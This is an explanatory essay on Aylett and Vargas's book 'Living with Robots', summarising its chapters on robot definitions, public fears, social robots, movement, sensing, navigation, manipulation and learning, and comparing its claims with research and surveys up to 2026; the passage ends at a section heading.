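# Living with Robots by Ruth Aylett and Patricia Vargas: What the Book Claims and How It Was Received

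## The book, its authors and why people fear or trust robots

*Living with Robots: What Every Anxious Human Needs to Know* is a popular science book by Ruth Aylett and Patricia Vargas about what robots can and cannot do. MIT Press published the hardback on 21 September 2021 and the paperback in May 2023. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, wrote the foreword. Each of the thirteen chapters has a question as its title, starting with "Why are we all so scared of robots?" and ending with "Could a robot have morals?" Most of the chapters in between cover one ability each.

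Both authors made their careers in robotics at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, where Aylett is now professor emeritus of computer science. On her profile page, *Ruth Aylett*, she describes more than 35 years of work in AI and robotics, most recently on social robots (robots built to interact with people as pets, helpers or companions) and on the ethics of AI in public settings. One of her projects studied whether a robot could help autistic people learn to recognise facial expressions. Vargas founded and directs the university's Robotics Laboratory, according to the author note in the paperback of *Living with Robots* (2023), and coedited *The Horizons of Evolutionary Robotics*. Researchers in evolutionary robotics try to produce a robot's control program or body by variation and selection, with much less design by hand.

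According to its library catalogue entry, Aylett and Vargas's *Living with Robots* (2021) is intended for "the average popular science reader" and aims to dispel fears. Publishers Weekly's review identifies the fear as robots taking over the world and the proposed cure as learning what the machines "really are". The publisher's blurb invites readers to see robots as human-made artifacts instead of "placeholders for our anxieties". The book therefore assumes that people fear robots largely because they misunderstand them, and that a better understanding will help.

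### What counts as a robot

For most people, the word "robot" calls up a large metal man, but when asked which robots they have come across, they usually mention a vacuum cleaner or a lawnmower. Aylett and Vargas start from this contrast in *Why there won't be a robot uprising any time soon*, an article they wrote to accompany the book.

According to Gabriela Arriagada Bruneau's (2021) review, *Living with Robots*, Aylett and Vargas require at minimum that a robot be able to react to and interact with changes in its environment. It must be an "embodied agent", with a body, a way of sensing its surroundings, and responses that it produces by itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair leg and turns away meets this definition, but a chatbot does not because it has no body.

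Other roboticists also require a robot to be intelligent. Anca Dragan of Berkeley, whom Linda Blair quotes in *Why are humans scared of robots?*, calls a robot "a physically embodied artificially intelligent agent" whose actions affect the physical world. By that definition, one could argue at length about whether a lawnmower that needs edging tape to keep it on the grass is intelligent enough to be a robot. Aylett and Vargas avoid this argument by treating intelligence as something a robot may have more or less of, and they discuss it in a separate chapter.

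The definition rules out some machines that nearly everyone calls robots. Aylett and Vargas's main example is the bomb disposal "robot". They put the word in quotation marks because a person steers the machine from a distance (teleoperation) and supplies the skill. Many machines fall in between. The operator of a Mars rover or an underwater vehicle makes some of the decisions, and the machine makes others, such as how to steer around an obstacle.

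Early factory arms fail the same test if it is applied strictly. An arm that repeats a fixed sequence of movements even when the part it should pick up is missing does not sense or respond to anything. Aylett and Vargas are less strict in practice and call the arms on today's assembly lines robots, though they stress that these are fixed to the spot and very specialised. They estimate that 90 per cent of the cost of such a factory goes into making the surroundings predictable enough for the arms to work. The definition also includes a few things that readers may not expect, such as cruise missiles, which they call "effectively robots".

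Anyone watching an impressive robot video should therefore ask whether somebody off camera is working the controls. If so, the video is evidence of what a person can do with the machine, but it is little evidence of what the machine can do alone.

### Old stories and human faces

The first chapter opens with Pygmalion, the sculptor of classical myth whose statue comes to life. According to Andy Hedgecock's Morning Star review, *What about the weapons?*, Aylett and Vargas then survey some 2,500 years of myth, fiction and intricate clockwork automata. People had firm ideas about artificial beings long before engineers could build a machine that sensed and responded.

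Unlike Pygmalion's story, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* ends unhappily. It gave its name to the "Frankenstein complex", the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's term for the fear that an artificial creature will turn against its maker. Aylett and Vargas connect this fear with the psychological finding that people sort others into an in-group and an out-group and favour those who share their ideas and values. In Arriagada Bruneau's summary of the argument, robots end up as "the others", which makes living with them mainly a question about human beings.

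The theory of out-groups helps explain why people are suspicious of robots, but it does little to explain why many people become fond of them or why some trust them too readily.

In the second chapter, on appearance, Aylett and Vargas say that people judge what a robot can do by how it looks. People expect a robot with hands to pick up a cup and one with a mouth to hold a conversation. Aylett and Vargas use the term "social affordance" for a form that lets people grasp intuitively what a robot is for. A humanoid robot, one shaped roughly like a person, is at a disadvantage because its shape suggests the whole range of human abilities and it has very few of them.

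A close likeness to humans also risks the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a machine that looks almost but not quite human. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the idea in 1970 and drew it as a curve. People warm to a machine as it becomes more humanlike, but just short of full likeness their liking drops steeply. It recovers only when they can no longer tell the machine from a human. Mori thought movement made the drop deeper. Arriagada Bruneau notes that Aylett and Vargas consider humanlike behaviour as well as looks, and that their chapter leaves readers wondering whether a humanlike robot is worth pursuing at all. The public seems to prefer machine-like robots, but only slightly. In a survey for the automation company Hexagon, which Food Logistics reported in *Robots Welcome in Warehouses and Factories, Not Hospitals or Schools*, 28% preferred machine-like robots and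 22% human-like ones.

### From movement to fear or trust

Aylett told Steve Tarter in *Living With Robots*, an episode of his podcast Read Beat, that when a thing seems to move on its own, people respond to it as though it were a social being. She says that humans are "wired" to do this, so they respond before they think about motors and software. If the thing also looks "even vaguely humanoid", people assume that it has human capabilities.

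On this account, fear and misplaced trust both come from crediting robots with capabilities they lack. Someone who thinks a robot has purposes of its own may worry that those purposes are hostile, which is the Frankenstein complex again. Someone who thinks it has understanding or kindness may rely on it for things it cannot do. Aylett and Vargas worry about this second mistake too. They argue that machines can model emotions but cannot feel them, and so cannot care, and they warn against using robots as substitutes for human carers.

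Films encourage this error. "No film has ever used a real robot," Aylett told Tarter, and she divided the history of screen robots by technique. At first actors wore costumes, as with R2D2 in *Star Wars*. Then came puppets, in films like *Short Circuit*, and now filmmakers mostly use post-production effects. Her claim is sweeping, but it matters for her argument. A screen robot moves with human skill because a human actor, puppeteer or animator produced the movement, so an audience that infers human abilities from it is, in a sense, right. The inference fails only when people apply it to a machine that no person is controlling.

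Aylett would rather people thought of robots as tools, like cars, planes and washing machines. She also remarked that young people who build robots for competitions soon find out how hard it is to make one do what they want. That experience is probably a better corrective than any book. The book relies on explanation, but if people's response to movement really is innate, knowing how a robot works may change what they believe about it without changing how they react when it rolls up to them.

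### Pets, butlers and companions

The eleventh chapter covers social robots, which are designed to exploit this response. They depend on people treating them as social beings, and nearly all of them succeed at first. Aylett and Vargas call this the novelty effect. People who meet a robot for the first time find it surprising, overlook its faults and overestimate its abilities. The surprise wears off, but a robot butler or a robot pet such as Aibo, Sony's mechanical dog, has to remain useful or good company for months, even after its owner has seen everything it does.

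The chapter's success story is Paro, a lap-sized robot shaped like a white baby harp seal and made for people with dementia. It wriggles and makes contented noises when someone strokes it, and it turns towards voices it recognises. According to Arriagada Bruneau, Aylett and Vargas credit its success to doing only a few things that suit its main users, including some that a person without dementia might dislike. In their own article, they write that clinical studies have shown "real benefits".

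The best evidence for that is a trial in Queensland, Australia. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, called it the largest and most rigorous Paro study up to that time. They enrolled 415 people with dementia, aged 60 or over, in 28 long-term care facilities, and randomly assigned each facility to one of three conditions. In nine facilities, 138 residents received Paro. In ten, 140 residents received a Paro with its robotic features switched off, in effect a plush toy. In the other nine, 137 residents had their usual care. A research assistant handed over the robot or the toy with the same short script each time, then left the resident alone with it for 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks. In earlier studies, a person had encouraged the interaction, which made it hard to tell whether residents benefited from the seal or from the person's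 company.

Assistants filmed the residents and coded the recordings for engagement, mood and agitation. The researchers reported differences between groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d), treating 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large. In the main analysis, residents with the working Paro looked at it more than the others looked at the switched-off toy (0.61) and talked to it somewhat more (0.29), but the two groups did not differ significantly in mood or agitation. Compared with usual care, Paro brought a little more pleasure (0.20) and slightly less agitation (0.12). The care staff's questionnaire showed no difference in agitation between any of the groups, although many staff left it incomplete.

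Moyle and colleagues also compared the groups week by week, and there the novelty effect appears in the numbers:

| Effect size (Cohen's d) | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure, Paro against usual care | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Pleasure, Paro against plush toy | 0.59 | not significant | not significant |
| Looking at the object, Paro against plush toy | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The extra pleasure shrank by more than half in ten weeks. The extra attention lasted, though partly because interest in the toy fell even faster than interest in the robot. By week 15, five weeks after the sessions stopped, the researchers found little sign of lasting benefit. They also recorded a rise in anger at weeks 1 and 5 among a few residents, for instance when Paro interrupted what they were doing or somebody took it away.

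So "real benefits" is fair, but they are mostly small, and a soft toy provides a good share of them. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a toy may serve where money is short. They also concluded that Paro should not replace staff time, which is close to what Aylett and Vargas say about carers. Newer work has not settled how much the robotics adds. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, a study from Japan, compared weekly sessions with sessions three times a week in six group homes. Every resident had Paro, so the design cannot separate the effect of the robot from that of a toy or of ordinary care.

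The chapter's negative example is Robovie 2, a social robot placed in a shopping complex in Osaka, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. In *Escaping from Children’s Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić and colleagues report that children persistently blocked the robot's way, some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it. When somebody stood in its path, the robot played a polite request to step aside, and if that failed, it set off in the opposite direction. Children gave it the most trouble when they were in groups with no adult watching.

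The researchers then built a statistical model of when abuse occurs and combined it with a simulator of pedestrian movement, so that the robot could predict abuse and leave early. Under the resulting rule, as Elektor described it in *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children*, the robot keeps away from people 1.40 metres tall or shorter, particularly in groups, and heads for taller ones. Brščić and colleagues found that this reduced the abuse in a real shopping mall.

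A child who insults a robot is treating it, at least in play, as something that can take offence. That fits Aylett's account of the social response, and it shows that the response can bring out cruelty as well as fear or affection. According to IEEE Spectrum, however, the Robovie 2 on patrol was remotely operated, which puts it at or beyond the edge of the book's own definition of a robot. The children reacted as they did anyway because apparent autonomy sets off the response, and people in a shopping centre can't easily check whether a robot is really autonomous.

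### How common the anxiety is now

Surveys in 2026 suggest that the "anxious human" in the book's subtitle is common, but questions about AI are a poor guide to feelings about robots because Americans more often associate "AI" with software. Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026) reports that 29% of adults think first of chatbots, and only 8% think first of robots and science fiction.

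Attitudes to driverless cars are one of the better measures of how people feel about robots in the book's sense, because the cars sense their surroundings and act on them, and people can picture riding in one. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be doing so. 43% said "not at all comfortable" and another 28% said "not too comfortable". Very few spoke from experience, as 93% said they do not ride in driverless cars.

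People's comfort with robots depends heavily on where the robots are used. In Hexagon's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, 63% were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, according to Compare the Cloud's *Hexagon study finds 86% of adults want clear robot rules*. For caregiving, only 12% would choose a robot over a person, Hexagon reported in *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026). Hexagon sells automation and has an interest in the subject, but its survey also found substantial worry about robots. In Britain, 52% feared that "something might go wrong" with robots, compared with 29% in South Korea, according to TechIntelPro's *Hexagon study reveals global divide in attitudes toward robotics*. Across the survey, 51% worried about hacking and misuse, while 41% worried about physical harm and 41% about job losses. J.D. Capelouto's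 *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (2026) describes a survey by Breakwater Strategy and YouGov in which Americans expected robots to start taking other people's jobs within five years, but not their own.

In *People Don’t Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens*, John Koetsier (2026) reports a survey in which 78% felt negative about humanoid robots, but 88% of the few who had interacted with one had a positive experience. Koetsier names neither the pollster nor the sample size, and people who seek out a humanoid robot may have liked the idea to begin with. The novelty effect could also explain the positive experiences, since Aylett and Vargas would predict a delighted first meeting with almost any social robot, including those that later bore their owners.

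Fear of AI is at least as widespread, and it is closer to the old stories of a creature that turns on its maker. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 9% felt more excited than concerned. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. These polls asked about software, however, which is not a robot by Aylett and Vargas's definition.

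## How robots move, sense, find their way and handle things

Chapters 3 to 6 of *Living with Robots* (Aylett and Vargas, 2021) cover movement, senses, navigation and touch. Unlike software that only answers questions, a robot needs these abilities to do things like keep its balance or pick up a cup. People use them so easily that they rarely notice how hard they are, and the book reassures readers largely by showing how bad robots are at them.

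### Movement

Chapter 3 explains movement in terms of degrees of freedom, the independent ways a body or machine can move. A door has one, because it can only swing on its hinges. A hand has six, three for position and three for orientation. A robot arm therefore needs at least six joints to position and turn its hand freely. Its software takes the six numbers that describe the hand's target position and orientation, works out an angle for each joint, and sends commands to the motors.

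Many robot arms have seven joints, roughly as many as a human arm. A person with a palm flat on a table can still raise and lower the elbow without moving the hand. Similarly, a seven-joint arm can reach a six-number target in infinitely many ways, which roboticists call redundancy. Redundancy helps the arm reach round obstacles, but the software needs an extra rule for choosing among the possible joint positions, such as moving the joints as little as possible, and must apply it repeatedly as the arm moves. Arriagada Bruneau reports the book's point that more degrees of freedom bring more redundancy, which adds complexity and requires more computing.

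According to the publisher's blurb, the book explains why robots can swim and fly but have difficulty walking. One likely reason is that a walking robot has to balance its weight over a small patch of floor and can fall if it mistimes a step, whereas water holds up a swimming robot even if a mistimed stroke sends it off course. In their own article, Aylett and Vargas call two-legged walking "tricky, not to mention power-hungry", and say that most designers stick to wheels. They add that real robots fall downstairs and run out of battery after an hour or two.

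*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, by Rodney Brooks, explains how walking humanoids use power to stay balanced. Brooks started building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992 and has since founded several robot companies. Human legs are springy because the Achilles tendon stores energy on one step and returns it on the next, and some purely mechanical walkers can walk down a gentle slope without a motor. Today's humanoids mostly have stiff legs and powerful electric motors. Sensors in the soles measure how the ground pushes back, and the software uses these measurements to find the "zero-moment point", where those forces have no tendency to tip the robot over. The motors shift the body to keep that point under the foot. If the point reaches the edge of the foot, the robot begins to topple.

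When the robot stumbles, its motors respond with a burst of energy, and if it falls anyway, its legs can hit a bystander with that energy. The danger grows sharply with size. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass (2 × 2 × 2), and Brooks reckons it needs at least eight times the energy. A full-size humanoid may therefore be unsafe to stand beside even if a half-size one feels safe, and he advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size robot when it walks.

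Designers borrow from animals to get round some of these problems. Arriagada Bruneau mentions birds, lizards and fish as models in the chapter, but notes that the ideal two-legged robot remains out of reach.

The claim that walking is difficult for robots has become dated since 2021, at least on flat ground. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), by Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University in The Conversation, reports that a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Fung points out that a running track is predictable and its finish line is fixed. Brooks's worry about falls still applies, because a faster robot would collide with more energy.

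### Senses

Chapter 4 deals with the numbers a robot gets from its sensors. A small colour image, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, has 307,200 pixels. Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the image takes 921,600 numbers, and a camera that takes 30 images a second produces more than 27 million numbers a second. None of these numbers is labelled with the object it belongs to, such as a cup. Aylett and Vargas compare the robot's task to working out what is on a billboard while seeing only individual coloured dots.

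Sensor readings are also slightly wrong, and engineers call the unwanted variation noise. A distance sensor facing a wall exactly 2 metres away might return 2.01, then 1.98, then 2.02. If the robot has time to take several readings, averaging them helps. Four readings halve the typical error, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. Averaging doesn't help a laser sensor detect a glass door, because the beam may pass straight through every time.

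This is why Aylett and Vargas distinguish data from information. Sensors supply data, but a robot needs information to act sensibly. The 921,600 numbers are data, and the robot can plan a grasp once it has turned them into information such as "there is a cup half a metre ahead with its handle on the left". According to Arriagada Bruneau's summary of the chapter, this conversion is demanding.

Since about 2012, engineers have mostly used neural networks for this step. These programs adjust millions of internal numbers during training until their outputs match the examples. Brooks stresses that people still build in a good deal of structure. Software first arranges the camera's numbers in a grid that keeps neighbouring pixels together. The network then looks for the same patterns everywhere in the grid, so a cat in the lower left corner registers the same way as a cat at the top.

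The results are now very good, but the remaining mistakes can be odd. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. That makes sense if the model failed to extract a detail from the image, because it then can't reason about that detail.

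Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models misread ordinary pictures. Still, *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses. Neither test involved a robot, but small error rates matter a great deal in robotics. If a robot clearing 20 objects from a table identifies each one correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will identify all 20 correctly only about 54% of the time.

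### Finding the way

Chapter 5 is titled "The Lost Robot". The simplest way for a robot to keep track of its position is to measure how far its wheels have turned and in which direction, but errors accumulate. If the heading is wrong by one degree, the robot ends up about 17 centimetres to one side after driving 10 metres. After 30 metres it is off by half a metre, which is enough to miss a doorway, and the robot cannot detect the error from its wheel count.

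The robot can use landmarks to correct the error if it has a map that shows them. In a new building it has no map, and it cannot draw one without knowing where it is. With simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), the robot does both at once, estimating its position from landmarks already on the map while adding new ones.

The basic step is a weighted average. Suppose the wheel count puts the robot 10.0 metres along a corridor, with a typical error of 0.2 metres. A reading from a door frame puts it at 9.8 metres, with a typical error of 0.1. The software weights each figure by one divided by the square of its error, which gives 25 for the wheels and 100 for the door frame:

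(25 × 10.0 + 100 × 9.8) ÷ (25 + 100) = 9.84 metres

The typical error of the combined estimate is 1 ÷ √125, or about 0.09 metres. It lies closer to the more reliable reading and is more accurate than either reading alone, as long as their errors are independent. The door frame's position on the map is also an estimate, so the software adjusts that too. When the robot returns to a landmark it saw at the start of its trip, it can correct its estimates for the whole loop.

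If the software mistakes one door for an identical one further along, a precise reading pulls the robot's estimated position to the wrong place. Moved furniture causes similar trouble. According to Arriagada Bruneau's summary, robots still depend heavily on the environments they have been trained on and struggle to perceive and anticipate anything new.

Driverless cars are a good test of how much has changed. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway outside Munich. Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. One of them recently left Brooks somewhere other than his home, after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line to customer support.

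A power cut in the city in December 2025 exposed a different weakness. When Waymo's cars reached traffic lights that had gone dark, they sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer, and stationary cars blocked the junctions. The cars could presumably still locate themselves, but knowing a car's position to within 9 centimetres does not settle what it should do in an unusual situation.

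Homes may be harder for robots to navigate than streets. Brooks, who cofounded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home. He dismisses the "homes" in videos of humanoid robots as film sets with wide, clear walkways.

### Touch and handling

Chapter 6 is about whether a person could shake hands with a robot. To hold an object, a robot has to find it, choose where to touch it, move its fingers there and squeeze with the right force.

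Gripping an object is harder than it sounds. A 300-gram mug weighs about 3 newtons. If a gripper holds it from the sides with two flat fingers, friction has to carry that weight, so each finger must press with at least the weight divided by twice the coefficient of friction. That comes to 3 newtons if the mug is dry and the coefficient is 0.5, but 7.5 newtons if the mug is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.2. A grip that strong might crush a paper cup. A robot can't easily tell from a camera image how slippery a surface is, whereas a person feels the first tiny slip and tightens their grip.

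Brooks describes human touch to give some idea of what the robot is missing. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

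According to the University of Oxford's *The science of human touch*, engineers can sometimes imitate a fingertip, but covering a whole soft body is much harder. One reason is that people actively press, slide and adjust to feel things. Billard (2025) argues in *Robots that share our spaces require proprioception and a sense of touch* that robots working around people will need both touch and proprioception, the sense of where one's own body is. Someone who reaches for a light switch with their eyes closed relies on both to avoid knocking over a colleague's coffee.

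The chapter also covers alternatives to motors. Electroactive polymers change shape under a voltage, and shape-memory materials return to an earlier shape when they warm up. Both can contract somewhat like muscle, and engineers can work shape-memory materials into textiles. Researchers are also working on humanlike skin, though this again raises the problem of the uncanny valley. Aylett and Vargas then briefly attack the idea of the singularity, the supposed point at which machines surpass people and go on improving themselves, before turning to prosthetics.

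Aylett and Vargas are optimistic about artificial limbs and exoskeletons. Roboticists have studied human arms and legs closely to build better robots, and amputees already benefit from artificial limbs based on that work. Aylett and Vargas say only cost and availability limit wider use of these limbs. They also describe small exoskeletons, which are powered frames that help people repeat exercises after a stroke, and suggest larger ones might one day help paraplegics. The wearer decides what to do with each of these devices, so the device can be useful without much understanding of the world.

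### Handling objects in 2026

Hedgecock quotes the book's verdict that general object manipulation is "not anywhere near feasible today". That was fair in 2021. Many developers have since switched to vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements for the robot. Such a model starts from a network already trained on text and pictures, so it does not have to learn what a teapot is from scratch. People then teleoperate a robot through a task hundreds of times, and the model learns to reproduce what they did.

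Brooks doubts that this can produce real dexterity. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to capture and store them, and that no equivalent exists for touch. Developers therefore train robots largely on video, which does not record forces. He also suspects that developers are training robots to learn the wrong thing, which is to choose the next movement directly from current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

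To show how much robot hands still had to improve, Brooks pointed to 15 household tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson had proposed in September 2025 as a "Humanoid Olympic Games". One was hanging up a man's shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that within months, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15. It spread peanut butter, used a key and washed windows, all without force sensors. A camera on the wrist shows the rubber fingers and the object bending, and the robot's model can infer the force from that.

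Holson had thought the key and peanut butter tasks would require force sensing, and he told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision could do. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. These results count heavily against Brooks's argument about touch, because Holson had shared Brooks's doubts and chose the tasks to be hard.

There is also some evidence that skills can move from one machine to another. Fung warned in The Conversation that a physical skill does not work like an app, because robots differ in their hands, joints and cameras. But Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) introduced a model in *π0.7* that has transferred a skill between robots. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the model folded clothes on two industrial arms, although it had learned to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones.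 It had used the industrial arms before, but for other tasks.

Doing a chore once is much easier than doing it whenever somebody asks, so success rates are more informative than videos. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) and *RxBrain* (2026) give figures from researchers testing robots in their own set-ups, the first with ten trials per task and the second with a hundred. Two more sets of figures come from companies. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, describes an 18-hour shift by a Gobano Robotics machine in a French industrial laundry. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports how humanoids from the company Figure performed in homes that were new to them.

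| Task | Where | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding white towels | One industrial laundry | 99.5% | DeGeurin |
| Setting a table | Researchers' set-up | 97% | *RxBrain* |
| Folding and storing glasses | Researchers' set-up | 95% | *RxBrain* |
| Short tasks with one arm | Researchers' set-up | 92.5% | *Beyond Data Scaling* |
| Tasks that need two arms | Researchers' set-up | 72% | *Beyond Data Scaling* |
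| Picking up rubbish | Researchers' set-up | 68% | *RxBrain* |
| Tidying living rooms, folding towels, making beds | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | Salvador |

The tasks differ too much for a strict ranking, but the top and bottom rows are still worth comparing. Gobano's machine hardly ever failed, but it handled one kind of object in one place, at 68% of a human worker's pace. Like the factory arms that Aylett and Vargas describe, it depends on predictable surroundings. Figure's robots had a task much closer to general handling, and a trial counted as a success only if they finished the whole task. They succeeded in 56% of trials. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded in only 9%, so more of the right data may bring further large gains.

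Later reports support Aylett and Vargas's advice to check impressive robot videos for hidden teleoperation. DeGeurin writes that Neo, a home robot, attempts laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual reality headset controls it remotely. In his January 2026 review of his predictions, Brooks said that humanoid makers' live demonstrations of manipulation were all teleoperated.

Viewers now also need to ask whether the robot has practised in the same room. Even when nobody is controlling the robot, its model may be reproducing movements that a person demonstrated at the same table. Holson says that Physical Intelligence's robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

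Factories are an easier place to start. The British company Humanoid plans to put 1,000 to 2,000 robots into plants owned by Schaeffler, a German maker of machine parts, by 2032, according to IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026). The first are due between late 2026 and mid-2027. Their initial work includes handling boxes, which takes far less dexterity than handling a shirt.

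Brooks predicted in 2025 that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Recent progress makes that prediction look too confident. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robot-control benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of systems built for robots. But Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

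Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a test that should help distinguish general skill from the effects of practice. A language model controls a simulated humanoid and practises each of ten tasks five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. If language models do take over the control of robots, the kinds of visual mistakes that Kelly and colleagues found will cause robots to make physical mistakes.

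So general object handling is no longer far from feasible, but it is not yet dependable, and some of it may still require the sense of touch that Brooks insists on. He wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had solidly demonstrated a robot helping an old person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet. Another of his examples is reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognising the objects there by feel and pulling out the right one. A wrist camera is little help with this because the pocket is dark. When Scientific American asked Holson how robots would find keys in a pocket, he said that nobody knows yet.

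## Whether robots can think, learn, work together and talk

Chapters 7, 8, 9 and 12 of *Living with Robots* cover intelligence, learning, teamwork and language. They contain most of the book's answer to people who fear a robot takeover.

### The case against a takeover

The case has five premises, some from the book itself and some from the article that Aylett and Vargas wrote to accompany it:

1. The intelligence of living creatures lies in coping with a messy, unpredictable world, and it depends on having a body.
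2. Skill in a closed world, such as chess, does not carry over to the real one.
3. Robots are bad at changing their plans and goals when circumstances change.
4. Internet access gives a robot data, not information, so it does not make the robot more dangerous.
5. Nobody knows how to build a robot with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

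If all five claims are true, a machine can excel at one task while being harmless in all others, and nobody knows how to build any other kind of machine.

Aylett and Vargas's example of the closed world is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They call it "a splendid generator of chess moves" that could not move the pieces itself. The rules of chess determine every legal move, and the board shows the whole position. Aylett and Vargas compare chess to a factory that engineers have arranged around its robot arms. A robot in a kitchen has no fixed list of possible moves, and much of what matters is hidden in cupboards.

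The premise about replanning depends on how engineers organise a robot's software. In the reactive layers, a sensor reading triggers a movement directly, so a pressed bumper makes the wheels reverse. This is fast but involves no planning. If a robot goes to fetch a cup and finds the kitchen door locked, its reactive layers keep it from ramming the door. It must then detect that its plan has failed and look for another way in, or fetch a glass from the dining room instead. According to Arriagada Bruneau, the chapter presents robots as poor at such replanning, and even people find it hard.

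Aylett and Vargas use their distinction between data and information to answer a fear familiar from films, that a robot will go online, absorb everything and develop grander aims. They argue that a robot that can't interpret a web page gains only more numbers from it, and these do not give it larger goals.

Hedgecock quotes the book's statement that researchers "do not currently have any idea" how to make a robot with AGI. He reports that this is because there is no widely accepted definition of intelligence and because existing technology cannot reproduce the flexibility of human behaviour or the complexity of the human nervous system.

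The premises about replanning and the internet concern only robots, while those about bodies and closed worlds concern intelligence in general. Deep Blue was not a robot in the book's sense. The AGI claim mentions a robot, but the reasons for it apply equally to software. This matters in 2026 because the most capable AI systems have no bodies.

### How a robot learns

Chapter 8 describes three types of machine learning. In supervised learning, people provide inputs with the right outputs, such as thousands of photographs labelled "cup" or "not a cup". The neural networks that interpret camera images learn this way, and with enough examples they can usually label new photographs.

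In unsupervised learning, the program looks for patterns in data that has no labels. It might sort a month of readings from a robot vacuum cleaner into three groups that turn out to match carpet, tile and wood.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. In one common version, the program stores a value for each action in each situation, which is its estimate of the total reward that will follow. After each try, it updates the value:

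new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × best next value − old value)

Suppose a robot is looking for its charger, and turning left at a certain junction has a value of 2. The robot turns left, earns a reward of 1 and arrives at a spot where the best available action has a value of 4. The discount, 0.9, makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. The learning rate, 0.5, moves the old value halfway towards the new evidence:

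2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 4 − 2) = 3.3

A second try with the same result would raise the value to 3.95, and each further try would bring it closer to 4.6. Because each value depends on the next one, the reward for reaching the charger gradually spreads back to junctions far from it.

A robot using this method has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, and these may include driving off the top of the stairs. The method is also slow. If a robot needs 10,000 trials of 30 seconds each, the trials take about 83 hours, not counting time for recharging and repairs. A thousand simulated robots running at normal speed would finish the same trials in five minutes, and falls would not damage them.

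However, what a robot learns in simulation can fail in the real world if the simulated physics is inaccurate. A robot that has practised on simulated dry mugs may drop a wet one. Engineers therefore vary the friction and weights in the simulation, so that the robot learns movements that work across a range of conditions, and then test or continue the training on a real machine. *An Excellent Non-Technical Overview Of Robotics*, a blog review of the book, particularly praises its discussion of combining simulation with real-world testing.

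The chapter also introduces two research fields that borrow from living things. Developmental robotics combines robotics with cognitive science and the study of development. In neurorobotics, researchers build artificial models of brain regions and run them in a robot's body.

Language models combine several of these ideas. A model first learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. This resembles supervised learning, except that the right answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to label it. Developers then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer.

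### Robots in groups

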